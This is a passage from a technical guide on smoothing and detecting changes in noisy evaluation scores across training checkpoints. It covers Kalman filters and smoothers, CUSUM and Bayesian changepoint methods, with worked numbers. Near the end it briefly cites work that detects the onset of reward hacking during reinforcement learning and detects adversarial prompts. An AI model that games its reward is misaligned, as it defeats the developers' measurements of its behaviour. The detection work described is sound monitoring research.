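Before it settles, the filter is an exponential average with a weight that varies over time, as *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) describes it. If we know nothing about the level at the start, the first score gets a weight of 1, and with q = 0.05 the next four get 0.51, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25. By the tenth checkpoint the weight is 0.205. If an exponential average rescales its weights to add up to 1, its weight on the newest score also starts at 1 but falls more slowly, to 0.56 and then 0.41. *Exponentially weighted estimands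 and the exponential family* points out that such differences last longest when q is tiny. With no drift, the filter never settles. Its weight on score number t is 1/t, so it is the plain average of all scores so far.

Varying weights are also useful later in a run if the checkpoints are unevenly spaced, as they are for Pythia. Drift variance grows in proportion to the gap, so after a gap ten times the usual length, the weight on the next score rises from 0.20 to 0.41. The filter can also give more weight to a score from a more precise test. If the developer tests one checkpoint on 400 questions instead of 100, the weight on that score rises to 0.32.

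The filter's error estimate is only as accurate as the drift model. In the steady state, the filter gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which combines 1.7 points of noise with the error from lagging behind the drift. At checkpoint 61, however, the filter has covered only a fifth of the jump, so its estimate is 4 points too low on average, but its stated standard error is still 2.2 points.

### Smoothers

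The centred mean is the noncausal counterpart of the trailing mean. With a width of 9, it averages the score at checkpoint t with the four before it and the four after it. The trailing mean at checkpoint t + 4 uses the same nine scores, so the centred mean produces the same curve, with the same noise, four checkpoints earlier. It passes the halfway point of the rise at checkpoint 61, where the change happens, but it starts to rise at 57.

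The noncausal counterpart of the Kalman filter is the Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother. It runs the filter forwards through the whole series and then works backwards from the last checkpoint. For the drifting level, the settled backward step is

s(t) = K a(t) + (1 − K) s(t + 1),

where a(t) is the filter's estimate and s(t) the smoothed one. This is another exponential average, run in the opposite direction over the output of the first. Combining the two passes gives the score j checkpoints away, in either direction, a weight of

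(1 − K)^|j| × K/(2 − K).

With K = 0.2, a checkpoint's own score has a weight of 0.111, each neighbouring score 0.089, and each score two checkpoints away 0.071. The squared weights add up to 0.056, so the standard deviation of the estimate's noise is 0.24 times that of a single score, compared with 0.33 times for the filter.

| Checkpoint | Trailing mean of 9 | Exponential average, K = 0.2 | Centred mean of 9 | Kalman smoother, K = 0.2 |
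|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 57 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 23% |
| 60 | 0% | 0% | 44% | 44% |
| 61 | 11% | 20% | 56% | 56% |
| 64 | 44% | 59% | 89% | 77% |
| 65 | 56% | 67% | 100% | 82% |
| 69 | 100% | 87% | 100% | 93% |
| Noise, in points | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

*Average share of the jump at checkpoint 61 that each estimate has covered, and the standard deviation of its noise.*

If the level drifts as the model assumes, the smoother's total error, including lag and blur, is 1.7 points, about a quarter less than the filter's 2.2. Smoothers can achieve similar gains in much more complicated systems. Jiang, Andreou and colleagues (2026), in *A Continuous-Time Ensemble Kalman–Bucy Smoother for Causal Inference and Model Discovery*, simulated a standard 40-variable model of the atmosphere and observed only half of the variables. At its best settings, their smoother had an error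 of 0.519, about a fifth less than the best filter's 0.654.

The advantage of using later scores shrinks towards the end of the series. At the last checkpoint there are no later scores, so the smoother gives the same estimate as the filter, with the same lag. The developer can't compute the centred mean for the last four checkpoints without shortening the window. The newest part of a smoothed curve will therefore change as more scores arrive.

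### Rises that appear before the change

In the table, both smoothers rise before checkpoint 61, although the true rate is flat until then. They rise only because they use scores from after the jump. At checkpoint 60, the centred mean includes the scores from checkpoints 61 to 64, so it has already risen by 44% of the jump.

In the running example the early rise is hard to tell from noise, because the jump itself is small. It is more misleading with a large jump. Take the noise-free step from 0.20 to 0.60 at checkpoint 61 that served to compare the definitions of onset. The Kalman smoother puts the success rate at 0.29 by checkpoint 57, which looks like a clear warning four checkpoints ahead. Applying two of the definitions to the smoothed curves, with the same tolerance of 0.05 and the same threshold of 0.50, gives these dates:

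| Estimate | First departure | Crossing of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 61 | 61 |
| Trailing mean of 9 | 62 | 67 |
| Exponential average, K = 0.2 | 61 | 67 |
| Centred mean of 9 | 58 | 63 |
| Kalman smoother, K = 0.2 | 55 | 64 |

Smoothing puts the first departure six checkpoints too early and the threshold crossing three checkpoints too late. Nobody watching the run could have acted on the early rise, because the scores up to checkpoint 60 show no sign of the change. A researcher can easily check for this by cutting the series off just before the suspected onset and smoothing it again. In this example, the early rise disappears. Likewise, if a researcher compares two series and has smoothed only one, the smoothed series will seem to lead the other even if both change at the same checkpoint.

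In a neuroscience simulation, a standard detector that uses past and future data placed the start of some episodes before they had begun. Zeng and Eden (2025), in *A state-space framework for causal detection of hippocampal ripple-replay events*, compared methods for finding brief episodes in which a resting rat's brain replays a route it has taken. They simulated the recordings, so they knew when each of the 198 episodes began. Two detectors that used only past data lagged. Zeng and Eden's own filter had only a short delay and found 194 of the episodes, but it was given the simulation's true parameters. Smoothing alone may not explain the standard detector's early starts, because that detector also extends each episode backwards for as long as the signal stays above its mean.

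A smoother can also be right to date a change earlier than a filter does. In another of their simulations, Jiang and colleagues estimated a hidden variable whose growth sets off bursts in an observed one. The filter could not detect the growth until it had affected the observed variable, but the smoother worked back from the burst and correctly recovered the earlier growth. An evaluation series could behave like this if some internal change came before the scores moved. The drifting-level model contains no such hidden trigger, so when its smoother places a rise before the first changed score, the rise is an artefact of the weights.

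### Why smoothing blurs a jump, and what to do about it

Both the filter and the smoother turn a jump into a slope because their model of the level allows only gradual drift. With K = 0.2, the drift has a standard deviation of 1.1 points per checkpoint. A 5-point jump in one step is 4.5 times that, which is nearly impossible under the model, so most of the change in the first score after the jump is attributed to noise.

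Fitting q to the data doesn't solve the problem and can lengthen the lag. Averaged over the 99 intervals in the series, a single 5-point jump produces the same squared movement as a drift with q = 0.01. The weight for that q is about 0.1, and the filter then doesn't pass halfway until the seventh checkpoint at the new level. A larger weight responds faster but lets more noise through. With K = 0.5, the filter reaches halfway at the first such checkpoint, but 2.9 points of noise remain. No fixed weights give both a flat line before the jump and an immediate response to it.

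A median filter uses the middle value of the window instead of the mean. On a noise-free step, a centred median of 9 puts the jump at the right checkpoint. At checkpoint 60 only four of the nine scores are high, so the median is still low, and at 61 five are high, so it rises. Noise makes the median rise early. When the jump is only as large as the noise, the old and new scores overlap so much that the median has already risen by about 44% of the jump at checkpoint 60, as much as the mean has. When the jump is five times the noise, it has risen by about 23%. The median is also noisier than the mean on flat stretches, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points against 1.7.

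A median of 9 scores also erases a rise that lasts only three checkpoints, so it is unsuitable when brief spikes matter. Methods that give outlying scores less weight have a related weakness, because the first score after a large jump looks like an outlier.

A different remedy is to change what the estimate penalises. The Kalman smoother finds the curve that minimises

Σ (y(t) − m(t))² + (1/q) Σ (m(t) − m(t − 1))².

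The second sum squares each movement of the level, so a slope of five 1-point steps adds 5 units to the penalty, while a single 5-point jump adds 25. Total variation denoising uses the absolute size of each movement instead, so the slope and the jump add the same amount, and the fitted curve tends to consist of flat segments with sharp steps between them. However, this penalty makes the steps too small. In a series like the running example, a penalty strong enough to keep half of all jump-free series completely flat would shrink the fitted jump by about a third, even with the split in the right place. Using a fixed penalty per jump, whatever its size, avoids the shrinkage and amounts to fitting changepoints.

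These penalties work best after the run. During the run, the developer can use a rule that detects changes and restarts the estimate when it finds one. *Online Identification of Time-Varying Systems Using Excitation Sets and Change Point Detection* (Leung, Hota and Paré, 2024) does this for simulated epidemics whose infection and recovery rates change abruptly. The method tracks the prediction error with an exponential average, tests whether the newest error is unusual, and clears the estimator's memory if it is. Without a restart, the estimator's predictions improved until the first change and were worse after it, because data from the old conditions still influenced the estimate.

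Whether a restart helps depends on the size of the jump. If an alarm restarts the Kalman filter at checkpoint 65 in the running example, the new estimate is based on a single score and has a typical error of 5 points. Without the restart, the estimate would have moved 67% of the way to the new level, with a typical error of 2.3 points, and it would have remained more accurate at every later checkpoint. If the jump had been 25 points with the same noise, the restart would have cut the error at checkpoint 65 from 8.4 points to 5. An alarm for a small change is therefore a good reason to examine the model more closely, but not to discard the old scores.

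### Waiting a few checkpoints

A fixed-lag smoother is a compromise between the filter and the full smoother. It estimates the level at checkpoint t after waiting for a fixed number of later scores, L. The centred mean of 9 scores is a simple example with L = 4. The Kalman version runs the filter up to checkpoint t + L and then takes only L steps backwards.

Most of the benefit of waiting comes from the first few later scores. If the drift model holds, waiting for L later scores gives a fraction 1 − (1 − K)^(2L) of the full smoother's reduction in error variance. With K = 0.2, this is 36% for one score, 59% for two, 74% for three and 83% for four.

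With L = 4 in the running example, the fixed-lag estimate has 1.4 points of noise, compared with 1.7 for the filter and 1.2 for the full smoother. It can still start rising before the change, but by no more than L checkpoints. It first exceeds half the jump at checkpoint 62, though the developer can't compute that value until checkpoint 66. The filter's estimate first exceeds half the jump at checkpoint 64 and is available immediately. The fixed-lag estimate therefore dates the change more accurately but reveals it two checkpoints later. A developer can run both, using the filter to decide whether to act and the fixed-lag estimate to decide which checkpoint to go back to.

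Andreou, Chen and Li (2026) let the lag vary in *An Adaptive Online Smoother with Closed-Form Solutions and Information-Theoretic Lag Selection*. In the turbulent systems they study, a new observation is sometimes informative about the distant past and sometimes only about the last few moments. A fixed lag wastes storage if it is too long and biases the estimates if it is too short. Their method revises an earlier estimate only while new observations reduce its uncertainty by a worthwhile amount.

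Storage is no concern for a series of 100 scores, but a shorter wait would be useful. How much an adaptive lag helps depends on how regular the series is. With evenly spaced checkpoints and constant noise, the benefit of each extra score is known in advance and doesn't depend on what the scores turn out to be, so the lag would settle at one value. With uneven spacing, the lag could vary. If checkpoints are ten times as far apart, with the same drift per training step, then q is 0.5, K is 0.5, and a single later score achieves 75% of the possible reduction. A developer with closely spaced checkpoints early in the run and widely spaced ones later could therefore wait for four scores at first and only one or two towards the end, though the later wait might still be much longer in training steps.

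### Smoothing the scores of a deployed agent

Zhang and Esposito, whose second reviewer made a real improvement look flat, applied a Kalman smoother to the scores of their job-interview agent. The agent was in use, not in training, and its developers changed it by updating its prompts, code and underlying models. The statistical problem is the same as in training, though, because they had 14 noisy batches of scores, covering 2,611 interviews between March and August 2026, and the agent's quality may have changed between batches.

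In the first of two stages, they used a regression to remove the difference in strictness and estimate a level for each batch on the first reviewer's scale. This adjustment raised the trend from 0.002 to 0.102 standard deviations per month. As a check, they calculated the trend from the first reviewer's scores alone, which need no adjustment, and got a similar 0.124. The adjustment assumes that the second reviewer was always stricter by the same amount, but the gap varied between 0.53 and 0.90 across the nine batches that both reviewers scored, more than chance would explain. The trend is therefore more reliable than the level of any single batch.

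In the second stage, Zhang and Esposito smoothed the batch levels with the drifting-level model, making the drift variance proportional to the time between batches and estimating its size from the data. The smoothed index rose from 0.05 in late March to 0.58 on 10 August, an improvement of 0.53 with a standard error of 0.07. A plain Kalman smoother treats the batches' errors as independent, but the batches with two reviewers all depend on the same estimate of the second reviewer's strictness. Zhang and Esposito accounted for this dependence, which only changed the improvement from 0.54 to 0.53.

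The gradual model described the index poorly. The estimated drift had a standard deviation of 0.075 per week, and the estimate was about the same, 0.086, when the level could jump freely on the three dates when the developers released updates. When Zhang and Esposito also allowed a free jump in late May, the estimate fell to zero. The largest shift, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last release, and the change log doesn't explain it.

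A few steps can thus look like continuous drift and raise the estimate of q. The smoother then gives more weight to each new batch and averages less, even during periods when nothing is changing. The reported drift, the spread between interviews and the average batch size imply that the weight on a new batch settles at roughly 0.8. The smoothed curve therefore stays close to the individual batches and blurs the late-May step only mildly, with about a fifth of the rise appearing one batch too early. If the level was constant between steps, averaging all the batches within each flat period would have given more precise estimates.

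The evidence for flat periods is inconclusive, though. Zhang and Esposito singled out the late-May step after seeing that it was the largest, and removing the largest change from any series makes the rest look steadier. The upper confidence limit for the remaining drift is 0.151 per week, twice the original estimate, so 14 batches are too few to rule out gradual change. The rate of critical failures fits the drift model better. Its smoothed curve rises from 2.8% to 6.3% in early May and falls back to 2.5% by August, with no shift that stands out.

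## Raising an alarm during the run

A smoothed estimate approximates the success rate, but the developer still has to decide whether the rate has changed. In the running example, the exponential average has 1.7 points of noise, so a value of 0.23 could come from the jump or from a few lucky scores. With an alarm rule, the developer decides before the run how much evidence of a change is needed to raise an alarm.

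Such a rule has to account for repeated checks. Suppose the developer raises an alarm whenever a new score is so high that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. Over the 60 checkpoints before the jump, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%. The average run length and the detection delay are more useful here than an error rate per check. The average run length is the mean number of evaluations before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the number of evaluations between a change and the alarm. A stricter rule increases both, so false alarms become rarer but real changes take longer to detect.

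### The cumulative sum

The standard rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It adds up small pieces of evidence that would mean little on their own. The developer first expresses each score as a number of standard deviations above the baseline, z(t), and then updates the sum:

W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + z(t) − k), starting from W(0) = 0.

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold h. The constant k, called the allowance, makes the sum drift downwards when nothing has changed, and the zero in the formula keeps the sum from going negative.

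In the running example, the baseline is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.05. With k = 0.5, a score of 0.20 subtracts 0.5 from the sum, a score of 0.25 adds 0.5 and a score of 0.30 adds 1.5. On average, the sum loses 0.5 per checkpoint before the jump, unless it is already at zero, and gains 0.5 per checkpoint afterwards. It therefore reaches a threshold of 5 about ten checkpoints after the jump.

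*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of work on sequential statistics, derives the rule from a likelihood ratio. Let f₀ be the probability distribution of the scores before the change and f₁ the distribution after it. A single score x provides evidence of log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) for the change. If the change came just after checkpoint ν, the total evidence up to checkpoint n is the sum of these terms from ν + 1 to n. Since ν is unknown, we take the value that maximises the total. When a new score arrives, the best starting point either stays the same or moves to the present, which gives the recursion that takes the maximum of zero and the updated total.

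For normally distributed scores and a jump of δ standard deviations, a standardised score z adds δ(z − δ/2) to the log-likelihood ratio of a jump against no change. The best allowance, k, is therefore half the jump (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). Here δ = 1, so k = 0.5, and reaching the threshold of 5 means the scores are e⁵ ≈ 148 times as probable if a jump happened at the most likely date as if nothing changed.

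| Threshold | Mean evaluations before a false alarm | Mean delay | Chance of a false alarm by checkpoint 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 8 | 15% |
| 5 | 930 | 10 | 6% |
| 6.7 | 5,000 | 13 | 1% |
| 7.4 | 10,000 | 15 | 0.5% |

*CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a jump of one standard deviation, watching for rises only.*

With a threshold of 5, the alarm comes at about checkpoint 70 on average, though in a single run the delay could easily be 5 or 20 checkpoints. The time before a false alarm also varies. In a simulation by SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, a CUSUM with an average run length of about 370 had a median of 255, because a few very long runs raised the mean. A developer who also wants to detect falls in the score can run a second sum in the opposite direction, which halves the average run length to about 465.

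The sum also gives an estimate of when the change happened, which is the first checkpoint after the sum was last zero. Starting there makes the likelihood ratio largest. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this rule to find where an attacker's text begins in a prompt. The estimate is available as soon as the alarm goes off, but it can be far from the true date. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, works through 15 simulated measurements whose mean rises by 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth. The sum passes the threshold of 5 at the twelfth, a delay of five measurements. It was last zero at the first, so the rule dates the change to the second measurement, six too early. The sum had fallen to 0.14 just before the real change, and a slightly lower measurement there would have brought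 it to zero and given the correct date.

### Control charts

The exponential average can also raise an alarm. The developer starts it at the baseline and draws a line at

baseline + Lσ√(K/(2 − K)),

where σ is the standard deviation of a single score, K the weight on the newest score and L a constant that sets the average run length. With K = 0.2 and L = 2.94, the line in the running example is at 0.249, just below the new level of 0.25. The average gets that high mostly because noise carries it the last part of the way.

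An older chart raises an alarm when a single score is more than three standard deviations from the baseline. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares all three:

| Jump, in standard deviations | Single score | Exponential average | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

*Mean number of evaluations before an alarm, watching for both rises and falls; K = 0.2 for the exponential average.*

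The exponential average and the CUSUM are almost equally fast, so a developer who already plots an exponential average loses little speed by adding an alarm threshold to it instead of using a CUSUM. The single-score chart has about a 40% chance of missing the jump in the running example, because each of the 40 checkpoints after the jump has only a 1-in-44 chance of setting off the alarm. It detects very large jumps fastest, so some users run it alongside a CUSUM.

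After an alarm, the developer may go back to an earlier checkpoint, change the training set-up and resume. The chapter describes a head start, which helps detect a failed fix sooner by starting the sum at half the threshold instead of zero. If the score is still one standard deviation too high, the head start cuts the mean delay from 10.4 to 6.4 evaluations, while the average run length before a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

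### Rules that combine all possible dates

The CUSUM keeps only the likelihood ratio for the best starting date. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up the ratios for all possible dates. If Λ(t) = f₁/f₀ is the likelihood ratio of the newest score, the total follows

R(t) = (1 + R(t − 1)) Λ(t), starting from R(0) = 0,

and the alarm goes off when R reaches a threshold. The 1 stands for the possibility that the change has only just happened.

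In *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) calculated the delays of both rules when set to an average run length of 1,000. If a jump of one standard deviation comes when the statistic is at its starting value, the mean delay is 10.3 evaluations for the CUSUM and 11.1 for Shiryaev–Roberts. If the jump comes after a long series of false alarms, each followed by a restart, the delays are 9.8 and 9.6. The choice between the rules therefore matters much less here than the choice of threshold. It matters more for a jump of a tenth of a standard deviation, but neither rule would detect that within 100 checkpoints.

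Shiryaev's own rule also uses a prior probability, ρ, that the change will happen at the next checkpoint if it hasn't happened yet. It calculates the probability that the change has already happened and raises an alarm when that probability passes a chosen level. With ρ = 0.01 in the running example, a first score of 0.30 gives a probability of 4%, a second raises it to 20% and a third to 54%. If the prior is right, this rule gives the best trade-off between the probability of a false alarm and the mean delay. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) shows that this rule becomes the Shiryaev–Roberts rule as ρ approaches zero.

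All these likelihood rules require the developer to specify the level after the change. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, replace that single level with a prior distribution over possible levels, and they allow for any number of changes. Their method keeps a probability for every possible run length, meaning the number of observations since the last change. For each new score it does the following:

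1. For each run length, it calculates how probable the new score is, given the earlier scores in that run.
2. It multiplies this by the run length's current probability.
3. It splits the result between a run that continues and a new run of length zero. The share that goes to the new run is the hazard, the assumed chance of a change.
4. It rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

The output is a set of probabilities, so the developer still has to choose an alarm rule. A workable rule would add up the probabilities of all short runs, say those of 20 checkpoints or fewer. If the hazard is constant, the probability of run length zero can't serve as the alarm by itself. A new run has no scores of its own yet, so this probability always equals the hazard, whatever the newest score is.

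Detecting a jump takes more data when its size is unknown than when it is known. Suppose the ten scores after the jump average exactly 0.25. If we know both the old and new levels, the likelihood ratio for a change at checkpoint 61 is 148. If we instead estimate the old level from the first 60 scores and give the new level a normal prior with mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.10, the ratio is only about 11. With a hazard of 1%, the odds are still about nine to one against a change at that checkpoint, although neighbouring checkpoints add some probability of a change.

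Adams and MacKay demonstrated the method on measurements from a drilled well, share prices and coal-mining disasters. The changes it found look plausible when compared with the data and known events, but Adams and MacKay didn't measure false alarms or detection delays, so the developer would have to estimate these by simulation.

| Rule | What the developer must specify |
|---|---|
| CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts | The distribution of scores before and after the change |
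| Exponential average | The baseline and the noise |
| Shiryaev | As for CUSUM, plus the chance of a change at each checkpoint |
| Bayesian online detection | The type of distribution, a prior for its unknown parameters and the chance of a change |

### How fast an alarm can be

In 1971, the statistician Gary Lorden defined the best alarm rule as the one with the shortest worst-case mean delay among all rules with at least a given average run length. The worst case covers both the time of the change and the scores before it. For the CUSUM, it occurs when the sum is at zero as the change happens.

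Lorden proved that the CUSUM is optimal in the limit of very rare false alarms. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal for every average run length above 1. Both results assume that the scores are independent and that we know their distributions before and after the change. Under those conditions, a more complicated rule can't improve the worst case, though it may do better on another criterion, as Shiryaev–Roberts does.

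Lorden's analysis also gives a simple formula for the delay:

delay ≈ log(average run length)/I,

where I is the average evidence per score after the change. For a jump of δ standard deviations, I = δ²/2, which is 0.5 in the running example. An average run length of 930 gives 6.84/0.5 = 13.7 evaluations, about a third more than the true delay of 10.4.

The formula overestimates the delay because it takes log 930 = 6.84 as the threshold, when a threshold of 5 is enough. Lorden's argument guarantees an average run length of at least e⁵ = 148 at that threshold, but the actual average is 930, about six times as long. This ratio stays roughly constant as the threshold rises, so the error in the delay does too. In the figures from Moustakides and colleagues, the formula is too high by 3.6 evaluations at average run lengths of both 1,000 and 10,000. The relative error shrinks only because the delay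 grows, and the average run length would have to be about 400 million evaluations for it to fall to 10%.

The formula predicts changes in the delay much better than the delay itself. Making false alarms ten times rarer should add log(10)/0.5 = 4.6 evaluations to the delay, and going from one false alarm per 1,000 evaluations to one per 10,000 does add 4.6.

### Watching many tests at once

Developers rarely follow just one test. Suppose they watch 50 tests over 100 checkpoints, each with its own CUSUM and a threshold of 5. At one false alarm per 930 evaluations, the 5,000 evaluations in a run where nothing changes will produce about five false alarms. If the tests' noise is independent, the chance of having none is about 1%.

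The simplest remedy is to raise the thresholds, which increases the delay only slowly. A threshold of 6.7 reduces the expected number of false alarms to one per run and raises the mean delay from 10 to 13 evaluations. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the run below 5%, each test needs an average run length of about 100,000. Extrapolating the figures from Moustakides and colleagues gives a threshold of about 9.7 and a mean delay of 19 evaluations for this. The alarm would still usually come before the end of the run.

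Developers can also keep the lower threshold and check each alarm by retesting the saved checkpoints, with several answers per question. This removes most of the sampling noise and takes little compute if there are only five alarms to check. It won't remove between-checkpoint noise. One bad checkpoint may raise the sums for several tests at once, so the resulting alarms aren't independent evidence of a change.

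### When the assumptions fail

These figures depend on a known, flat baseline. A baseline estimated from the first 20 checkpoints has a standard error of 1.1 points. By a standard approximation, a baseline 1.1 points too low cuts the average run length from 930 to about 170, while one 1.1 points too high lengthens the mean delay from 10 to 16. Using more early checkpoints reduces the error, and a wider limit allows for what remains. In an example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* with 100 baseline measurements, L has to rise from 2.94 to 3.38 to give 90% confidence that the average run length is at least 465.

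Most scores improve during training, so comparing them with a fixed baseline will eventually set off an alarm even if the improvement is steady. When the success rate rises by 0.1 points per checkpoint, the sum passes 5 at checkpoint 47 without noise and usually earlier with it. The remedy is to subtract a forecast of the trend from each score and monitor the difference.

The forecast mustn't adapt too quickly, or it will absorb the change. If we monitor the difference between each score and the previous value of an exponential average with K = 0.2, the jump contributes 1 standard deviation at first, then 0.8, 0.64 and so on. With the allowance subtracted each time, these total less than 1, far short of the threshold. But a forecast that extends an old trend can be too imprecise. A straight line fitted to the first 30 checkpoints has a standard error of 4.9 points by checkpoint 61, about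 as large as the jump. A reasonable compromise is to refit the line at every checkpoint but leave out the latest ten scores, which reduces the standard error at checkpoint 61 to 1.9 points.

**Correlated noise.** A slow fluctuation in the model can keep several scores in a row above the baseline, and the CUSUM counts each one as separate evidence. Suppose the between-checkpoint noise in the running example has a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring checkpoints, halving with each further step. By a rough approximation, the average run length is then between 100 and 200 instead of 930. The problem is easy to miss because sampling noise reduces the correlation between neighbouring scores to 0.18, and an estimate of it from 60 scores has a standard error of 0.13.

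To account for correlation between neighbouring checkpoints, the developer can simulate series with the estimated correlation and raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. The developer can also average neighbouring checkpoints into blocks, which weakens the correlation but means waiting for each block to finish. In both cases it is safer to estimate the correlation from several earlier runs than from the start of the current one.

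The CUSUM still works, but more slowly, if the jump is smaller than the developer expected. For a jump of half a standard deviation, a CUSUM with an allowance of k = 0.5 has a mean delay of 38 evaluations. One designed for that jump, with k = 0.25 and a threshold of 8.6, takes 31 at a similar average run length. The allowance should therefore be half the smallest jump that matters. If both small and large jumps matter, the developer can run two sums with different allowances and raise both thresholds slightly to offset the extra false alarms.

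Another approach is to estimate the size of the jump separately for each possible date. *Change-Point Problems* (2011) describes how to do this for a complete series, by replacing the unknown levels with the values that best fit the data. During a run, one can repeat the calculation at each checkpoint. The threshold has to be higher than when the size of the jump is known, because the best-fitting level will always fit some of the noise.

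A CUSUM also detects a gradual rise, but later than a sudden jump. Suppose the success rate takes 20 checkpoints to rise from 0.20 to 0.25. Without noise, the sum stays at zero until the rate passes 0.225, and it reaches 5 at the 25th checkpoint after the rise begins. After a sudden jump to 0.25, it would reach 5 in 10 checkpoints. An estimate of when the rise began, based on the last checkpoint with a zero sum, would also be ten checkpoints late.

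Reducing the allowance to k = 0.25, with a threshold of 8.6, raises the alarm only one checkpoint earlier, but the estimated date of the change is five checkpoints late instead of ten. Developers who expect a gradual change can compare settings with the software in *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024), which calculates average run lengths for a steadily drifting mean.

**Scores near zero.** Models often start with almost no right answers on tests for dangerous capabilities, and the normal distribution is a poor guide to scores that low. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 100 questions will give four or more right answers about 2% of the time. Four is about three standard deviations above the mean, and a normal distribution would give a score that high only about 0.1% of the time. Using the likelihood ratio for right and wrong answers directly avoids this error. If the aim is to detect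 a rise from 1% to 5%, each right answer adds log(0.05/0.01) = 1.61 to the sum and each wrong one subtracts 0.04. A score of 3 out of 100 then adds 0.8, and a score of 5 adds 4.1. This calculation includes only sampling noise, so the threshold needs to be higher if the model itself also fluctuates.

### Uses on language models

In 2026, researchers applied the CUSUM to language models, but the clearest examples monitor a stream of tokens rather than a series of checkpoints. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tries to detect when a model starts making things up within a single answer. A CUSUM that assumes normal distributions for 33 measurements per token had a delay of 41 tokens, far above the theoretical minimum. The paper attributes the gap to the assumed distribution, which treats the measurements as independent. A developer who combines many test scores into one CUSUM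 could make the same mistake. The normal distribution is usually adequate for a single score well away from 0 and 1.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* monitors how uncertain a model is about each token of a prompt. Its main experiments use no allowance and the threshold that best separates attacks from ordinary prompts. That may work for short prompts, but it would be a bad setting for a training run because the sum has no downward drift without an allowance, and a threshold of 5 would give a false alarm about every 38 evaluations.

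One study tested three alarm rules on self-supervised training, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. Work on reward hacking has used simpler rules. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the onset of hacking at the first step where two smoothed signals both pass their thresholds. The average run length of such a rule isn't known in advance, so the developer has to measure its false alarms on runs without hacking. The 325 logged training runs behind *SimHack* (2026), which its researchers plan to release, could provide a much better test of the CUSUM than simulated series, since they record hacking step by step under 33 training recipes.

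## Dating the change after the run

An alarm rule can use only the scores available at the time, so it has few scores from after the change to estimate when it happened. Once the run is over, a researcher can use the whole series. In the running example, that series includes 40 scores from after the jump, compared with about ten when the CUSUM raises its alarm.

### Fitting two levels

The usual method is least squares, which applies the changepoint definition directly to the noisy scores. It tries every possible split of the series and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared distances from the two means. Bai (1993), in *Least Squares Estimation of a Shift in Linear Processes*, shows that the same split maximises

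√(k(T − k)/T) × |mean after − mean before|,

where T is the number of scores and k the number before the split. Divided by σ, the standard deviation of the noise, this is the difference between the two means in standard errors.

The square root corrects for the extra noise in the mean of a short segment. In a series of 100 scores, the difference between the means is five times noisier if only one score comes before the split than if 50 do. Without the correction, the largest difference would often be at one end of the series.

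In the running example, the difference averages 4.9 standard errors at the correct split, after checkpoint 60. It averages 4.4 at splits five checkpoints away and about 4.0 at splits ten away. These differences rise and fall together from series to series, because neighbouring splits divide the scores in nearly the same way. A split after checkpoint 50 therefore gives a larger difference than the correct one in only about 7% of series. But many other splits could also give a larger difference, so least squares finds the exact date only a little over a quarter of the time.

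Fitting a step by least squares gives a date for any series, even if the series contains no step. If the score rises in a straight line, the best split is in the middle, although the score rises no faster there than anywhere else.

### Testing the best split

Even a series with no change has a best split, so the researcher also needs to know whether the two means differ by more than chance would explain. An ordinary significance test assumes that the researcher chose the split before seeing the scores, in which case chance produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors 5% of the time. Least squares instead picks, from 99 possible splits, the one with the largest difference in standard errors. By a standard approximation, that difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors in about half of all series with independent noise and no change.

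For a series of 100 scores, the threshold has to be about 3.1 standard errors to bring the false positive rate back to 5%. The jump in the running example passes this stricter test more than 95% of the time.

A researcher can also find the threshold by shuffling the scores thousands of times and recording the largest difference each time. Shuffling removes any correlation between neighbouring scores, so this threshold is too low if the noise is positively correlated.

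### Several changes

A series with several changes needs several splits, and an extra split reduces the sum of squares even if it only fits noise. Changepoint methods therefore add a penalty for each change. They minimise

sum of squares + β × number of changes,

so an extra change has to reduce the sum of squares by more than β. A common choice, based on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), is β = 2σ² log T. For 100 scores this is 9.2σ², which for a single change amounts to a threshold of 3.0 standard errors. A flat series then gets a false change about 6% of the time. A penalty of 30σ² would almost eliminate false changes, but it would miss the jump in the running example about two times in three.

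The penalty depends on σ, and real changes can easily inflate the estimate of σ. The ordinary variance of all 100 scores in the running example is 24% higher than the noise variance, because it includes the jump. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe simulations in which this error made a series of significance tests detect too few changes. Researchers can fix this by estimating σ from a fit that allows more changes than they expect.

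**Binary segmentation** finds the best single split, keeps it if it passes the penalty, and then searches each part in the same way until no further split passes. It is simple, but it can miss changes that can only be detected together. For example, the earlier curve spikes from 0.20 to 0.60 at checkpoints 40 to 42. If the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.05, the spike is 8σ high. Leaving noise aside, the best single split reduces the sum of squares by only 8σ², less than the penalty of 9.2σ², so the search may stop without finding either change. Two splits, one on each side of the spike, would reduce the sum by 186σ².

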